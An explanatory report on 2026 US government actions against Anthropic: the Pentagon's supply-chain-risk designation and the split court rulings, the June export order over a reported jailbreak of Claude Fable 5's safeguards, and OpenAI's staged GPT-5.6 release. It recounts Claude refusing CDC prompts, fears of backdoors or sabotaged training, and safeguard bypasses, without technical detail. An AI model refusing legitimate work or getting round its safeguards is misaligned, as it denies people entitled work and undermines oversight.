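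The formal determination of 3 March was much narrower. The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each based on a different statute, and both applied only to the department's own procurement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence companies. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department had already begun dropping Claude in response to Trump's post.

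A standard clause in federal contracts requires contractors to check a government database for such exclusions at least every three months, find out whether they use an excluded product in performing the contract, and report any use within three business days. They may keep using Claude in unrelated commercial work. But National Law Review says it is unclear whether the clause covers a personnel or accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports the contract only indirectly. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the question, which would give Hegseth part of what he demanded in his post.

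According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The article gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related work, about a month after the 180-day period ended.

### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could insert malicious code into military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statutes define risk in similar terms, but differences in their wording decided the two cases.

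| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it applies to | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require any | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay if the need is urgent |
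| Court that hears challenges | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Because the 2018 Act sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

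### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, pending a full decision. Michael called her ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

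The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. The government largely gave up this argument in court. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using.

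The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to fail. Lin answered that many software suppliers could sabotage an update. The government's only reason to suspect Anthropic in particular was that it had asked questions and publicly defended its terms. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, and that a company that states its conditions openly is not an "adversary".

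Lin's finding of retaliation rested on the same evidence. Michael had written that the risk increased because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years before the dispute and had given the company a top-secret clearance. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not convinced, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, to say that the two sides were "very close here". She reasoned that the Pentagon would not have been finalizing a contract with Anthropic if it really feared sabotage by the company.

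She also found procedural faults. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

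### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion pending its decision, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court weighed that harm against having judges decide how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

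On 25 September the panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), is by Judge Gregory Katsas, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The argument runs as follows:

1. To "manipulate" something can mean simply to arrange, operate or control it, with no bad motive.
2. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so it manipulates the design and operation of the product.
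3. A model with such restrictions may decline a task, and the statute covers acts that "deny" the use of a system.
4. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed.

On this reading, the statute depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a line quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic's good faith, which had helped its case before Lin, therefore no longer mattered. The majority accepted that Lin's conclusion was reasonable under the narrower wording of § 3252.

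The two courts described the technology differently. Lin called the military usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the majority believed Anthropic could enforce it through training. Both can be true, because Anthropic cannot access a model that the Pentagon has installed but decides how to train the next one. How serious the risk is depends on whether the Pentagon's tests would catch an unwanted refusal before the model went into service.

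The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The government's briefs in San Francisco repeatedly mentioned one incident, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained restrictions can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weaker evidence about the military version, which has fewer restrictions.

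Anthropic's other arguments failed too. It said the Pentagon could have ended the contract without labeling the company a security threat. The judges thought an ordinary termination for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and they accepted the Pentagon's preference for cutting ties outright over slowly reviewing every system that used Claude. The Pentagon also had not given Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 Act requires. The majority called this a harmless error, reasoning that an earlier reply from Anthropic would not have changed the decision.

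Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. When a general phrase ends a list, courts often read it in light of the items before it. She therefore took "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", to mean manipulation by deceptive and hostile means. MeriTalk quotes her warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor with terms the secretary dislikes must agree to his demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". According to National Law Review, even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a supply-chain risk under that reading, because it could "deny" the government access.

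Congress chose wider words in 2018 than in 2010, and the majority can argue that it meant to change something, but "any person" only widens the group of people who can pose a risk. Which acts count still depends on "manipulate", and Henderson's reading gives effect to that word without treating ordinary licence terms as threats. The requirement that an exclusion be necessary for national security limits the secretary under either reading, though less when judges defer to him as much as this majority did.

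### Was it retaliation?

The statutes' wording explains why the courts disagreed about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority noted that the company had argued publicly for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published essays on the subject.

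Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority. He tied the designation to the contract term and set a deadline, which suggests he would not have designated Anthropic if it had signed. But the government weakened this point in San Francisco by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation.

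The breadth of the first measures is the best evidence of retaliation. Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons gives the Pentagon a reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems, but it gives the Treasury no obvious reason to stop using Claude and contractors no reason to end commercial dealings unrelated to defence. Lin reviewed those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion, for which a contract dispute is a more plausible explanation.

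### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

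A week later, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs in support, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the majority's definition, which could cover many kinds of supplier. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

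For now, the § 4713 exclusion is in force, and Lin's permanent injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and the related agency measures. Even if Anthropic ultimately won, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it would lose its legal basis for making contractors drop it.

The day after Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, Michael repeated that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He told CNBC that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that weapons developers make up the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much wider than the two in the court record.

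### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work that month. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

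OpenAI's agreement also allows use for all lawful purposes, so the value of those prohibitions depends on whether they go further than existing law. Amodei thought they had little value. In a memorandum to his staff, published by The Information, he called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and he wrote the memorandum on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. He also told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for backing AI regulation, a claim best considered alongside the company's lobbying and political spending.

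Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. As Anthropic's rivals, the two companies had a commercial reason to welcome its exclusion, but the majority's reading of § 4713 would also apply to them if they later enforced a restriction that the Pentagon disliked.

Michael explained in May that adding a model to classified systems takes much more work than putting software on a public cloud, and that the Pentagon had relied on Anthropic alone. In remarks quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, he said the department would "never again" depend on a single model. With several suppliers, any one company has less power to insist on its own terms.

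The government has also tried to make the Pentagon's term standard in other agencies' contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause that would require AI suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The clause would let an agency reject a company with a usage policy like Anthropic's without finding that the company was a risk.

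### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic said in court filings that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by "50–100 percent", and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The $200 million agreement would have brought in at most about $100 million a year, so nearly all of the claimed loss would have to come from contractors and other customers.

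More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the Pentagon's designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that the designation did not cover.

The estimate of billions assumed that all the measures would stay in force, including the ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin blocked both within a month, so the remaining exclusion should cost Anthropic less. In November, however, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing foreign news reports, still reported that Anthropic was claiming billions in lost business. No court has quantified the damage.

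Investors evidently did not think the exclusion threatened the company's survival. The D.C. Circuit noted a reported valuation of more than $900 billion, and on 19 November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share, raising $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market listing. The shares closed that day at $97.17. Anthropic might have been worth still more without the dispute, so these figures do not disprove the claimed losses, but they make it less plausible that the measures could cripple the company, a possibility Lin had taken seriously.

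Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon used them in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. In June, the government issued an export order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

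## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it thought the company restricted Claude too much, the Commerce Department imposed an export control on two of the company's models. Officials thought Anthropic had not protected a new model well enough. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards and made several promises about future models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

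### From release to withdrawal

The two models are different from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small group of partners in April under Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Mythos model that the National Security Agency reportedly began using that month was the preview. At the time, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

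On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because its users need it to find software flaws so they can repair them.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He demanded a licence for any export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by Business Standard, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. "Foreign person" excludes US permanent residents, so the order was slightly narrower than press reports about "all foreign nationals" suggested. It still covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, the foreign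 staff of American customers, and allied governments.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers and left its older models running. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That was too little time to build an identity check for a mass-market product. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order required a licence only for foreigners.

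Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

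The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so on paper a foreign engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Releasing Mythos 5 first made practical sense, though, because officials could check its users one by one. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safeguards had to work against everyone.

| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
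|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations |

By 1 July Mythos 5 no longer required a licence either, but the government still influenced who could use it, because Anthropic was agreeing with the government which further partners could have access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American. Semafor had reported that American officials thought one earlier partner, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

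### Two accounts of the cause

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to press reports collected in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted American officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director then told Dario Amodei that the National Security Agency had verified the problem.

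Officials blamed the order on Anthropic's reaction. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He claimed the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents both this account and the company's.

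Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It disputed that such a finding justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said that if the government applied that standard to every developer, they could release almost no new frontier models.

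By the end of June, Anthropic had tested the claim more fully. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it concedes that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model the company tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Both accounts could be accurate about the bypass, since the National Security Agency could confirm that it worked without showing that it gave an attacker anything new. If Kimi can do the same work, withholding Fable does not keep that capability from China. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and needed this result, but outsiders can repeat the comparison on the other models, and Lutnick's letter of 12 June contained no evidence against the result.

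The government's better argument was about what the next bypass might allow. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Fable uses the same underlying model with safeguards, and Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find a "universal" jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who learned of one bypass three days after release had some reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

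That reasoning would apply to any developer with a similar model, but Lutnick sent the letter only to Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. None of this shows that the earlier quarrel caused the order, and Lutnick's quick retreat is evidence against a plan to cripple Anthropic. But Lutnick had not named a standard that the company had failed, so critics had little else by which to judge the order.

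Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him for one on 18 June. In their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated them all the same way. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. The answer to this last question would help settle whether Sacks was right to call the order a last resort.

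### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to send "is-informed" letters about military-intelligence users. He also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, accept that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

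The order is hard to justify because of its reach. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies, but only about particular customers. The government could answer that Anthropic did not know who its users were, so a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a Canadian programmer. That is a fair point about anonymous accounts, but it does not explain the ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company can identify.

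Section 4817 also poses a procedural problem. The House members asked whether the department had completed the section's interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. The order arrived on a Friday evening and took effect at once, which left no time for public notice. The department would have to argue that it can impose an interim control before completing that process.

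It was also unclear which item was controlled. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not say which controlled item Fable or Mythos was needed for. The regulations do list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with AI models in mind.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered only weights, and BIS believed at the time that no existing model met its criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. In the June 2026 order, Lutnick named the models themselves, so Mayer Brown called it the first attempt to control a whole model as technology.

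### Is access to a model an export?

When a foreign customer sends Fable 5 a question over the internet and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. To call this an export, the government has to identify something that passes to the customer, and three things could qualify.

Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

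A model's answers do reach the user, and an answer containing information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool might count as "technology" by itself, a theory that Rozenshtein has raised. This seems to be the government's best argument, but it covers only dangerous answers. An explanation of how to fix a spreadsheet does not need an export licence. To justify a ban on all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

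For ordinary software, BIS had rejected the theory that access is itself an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The cloud industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on BIS's website after the June order. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it, because it reveals nothing.

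The regulations exclude machine-readable object code from the deemed-export rule, so that rule does not require a licence to give object code to a foreign engineer in California. A customer of Fable 5 receives less than that engineer, because the customer never gets a copy of the model.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers can be used to reproduce the model. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a skilled programmer can laboriously recover source code from object code. That possibility has not made object code a controlled release.

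The comparison favors Anthropic a little too much. A distiller can copy the model's abilities without recovering its weights, and can send the questions automatically. Still, distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it would justify limits on heavy users or particular companies more easily than a ban that stops a Canadian lawyer from asking a single question.

The government's theory has another problem, because the export regulations don't cover software that a company has widely disseminated. If using Fable 5 over a network amounts to receiving it, then Anthropic had disseminated it to the general public before the order arrived. The government could say that customers had received nothing they could pass on, but then it is hard to say what Anthropic had exported.

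In January 2026 the House passed a bill to close the same gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of American technology. Lawyers treated the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have this power. A bill that has not become law is weak evidence of what older statutes mean, since its supporters may only want to remove doubt about existing law. This bill is stronger evidence than most because it is consistent with BIS's own published advice.

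The Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but sanctions law would not clearly have been a better fit. The Act protects "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of BIS's letters. On balance, the order was easiest to defend where it kept foreign employees away from the weights, and hardest to defend where it stopped customers from using the model.

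### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers sued. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, and could hope to settle before a judge ruled.

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, employs Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion told the court that it had lost its main development tool overnight and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to OpenAI or any other developer. Anthropic's spokesperson, by contrast, said the company was "grateful to the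 administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

Legion dropped its case after the controls ended (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so the court never issued a judgment on the government's theory. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case also ended without a final ruling on the law after officials relaxed the rules. His claim was stronger than Legion's in one respect, because he wanted to publish his own code, while Legion wanted to use another company's service.

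### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic first changed the product by training a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, it goes to the older Opus 4.8 and the user is notified. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought so of the old safeguards, the case for the order looks weaker, but only Anthropic has reported their view.

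The company also made promises about its conduct. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. In his letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, he explained that he was lifting the restrictions because the company had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, as DW reports. Anthropic published a more detailed list that day. It undertook to:

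- give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them
- provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
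- work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers

The company says the list combines existing work with new offers, so it is hard to tell how much Lutnick obtained through the order. American officials had already helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The list does not give the government a veto over models, but the agency may not need one because it can send another letter.

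Anthropic could accept these terms far more easily than the Pentagon's, because Lutnick wanted stronger safeguards and more testing, while Hegseth had asked it to remove restrictions it cared about. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found the risk unacceptable, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. So when the company protested on 12 June, it objected to the process and called for a statutory procedure with clear rules and technical evidence. It repeated that demand when the controls ended.

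Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so officials would need to check the scores themselves. Even a lenient scale, though, would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June.

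No general rule on AI models appears to have followed the export order. The executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. Holland & Knight explain that BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 covers chips and removed the unenforced control on model weights. A developer therefore still cannot look up whether its next model will need a licence, and BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did in June.

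## OpenAI's staged release and the White House agreements

Two weeks after the export order on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the release of its newest model at the government's request, though no order required it to. On 26 June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations whose names it had shared with officials, and on 9 July it released the model to everyone. A company that cooperates this early can influence the terms and avoid withdrawing a product from paying customers, but its cooperation also spares officials from having to show that they had the power to compel it.

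By May 2026 every major American developer had already made a voluntary agreement to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what the model itself could do.

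### The executive order of 2 June

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A model that was dangerous only because of what it knew about biology would fall outside that definition. Developers can use the review to do three things:

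1. ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners"
3. choose those partners together with the government

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model. Fortune (2026) describes it as ending with the broader release, but the public may have to wait longer because Trump set no limit on the partner stage. Companies had bargained over the length of the period. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to a note by the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

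Under section 3(c) of the order, "voluntary" means that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The section does not ban such requirements, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on export law when he stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order. Developers cannot enforce section 3(c) in court, since the order gives them no rights against the government. A company may decline the review, but neither declining nor accepting protects it from an export letter.

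OpenAI had offered to cooperate before that letter. On 5 June George Osborne, one of its executives, said the company would let federal agencies assess its frontier models before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026). Fear of being treated like Anthropic therefore can't fully explain OpenAI's conduct. The company had also accepted the Pentagon's contract terms in February.

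### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff on 24 June that the limited release was the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible, The Information reported. He spoke to Lutnick the same day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

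Officials were worried about hacking. Quartz (2026) reports that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports more modest results for Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with the older Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "critical" level in its safety framework, though it conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way of combining a model with other tools.

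OpenAI said it agreed to the request because it thought a limited preview was the surest route to a general release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. It called the preview a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn whether its new safeguards blocked misuse without obstructing ordinary work. It might therefore have staged the release in some form anyway, although Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred approach.

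Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Axios called the partners government-approved, as does *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, which puts their number at around 20. If officials approved the list, they were deciding who could buy the product even though no law required a license for it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given the company a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official rejected the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI announced the public release that night. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back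 and forth" with officials, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not specify the changes, so it is hard to tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer or only delayed its release.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | Export order with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Duration | 18 days under the order | 13 days between preview and general release |
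| Customers with access meanwhile | None for 14 days, then over 100 organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 organisations |
| Open to the public | 9 June, then again from 1 July | 9 July |

OpenAI's 13-day delay was only five days shorter than Anthropic's, and the public got Fable 5 back eight days before it got GPT-5.6. The 13 days may understate the delay, because officials had been looking at the model before the preview began. OpenAI gained more from avoiding the disruption Anthropic faced when it had to withdraw a model that customers were already using. Altman could also plan for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview, which is roughly what happened.

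### The unpublished framework

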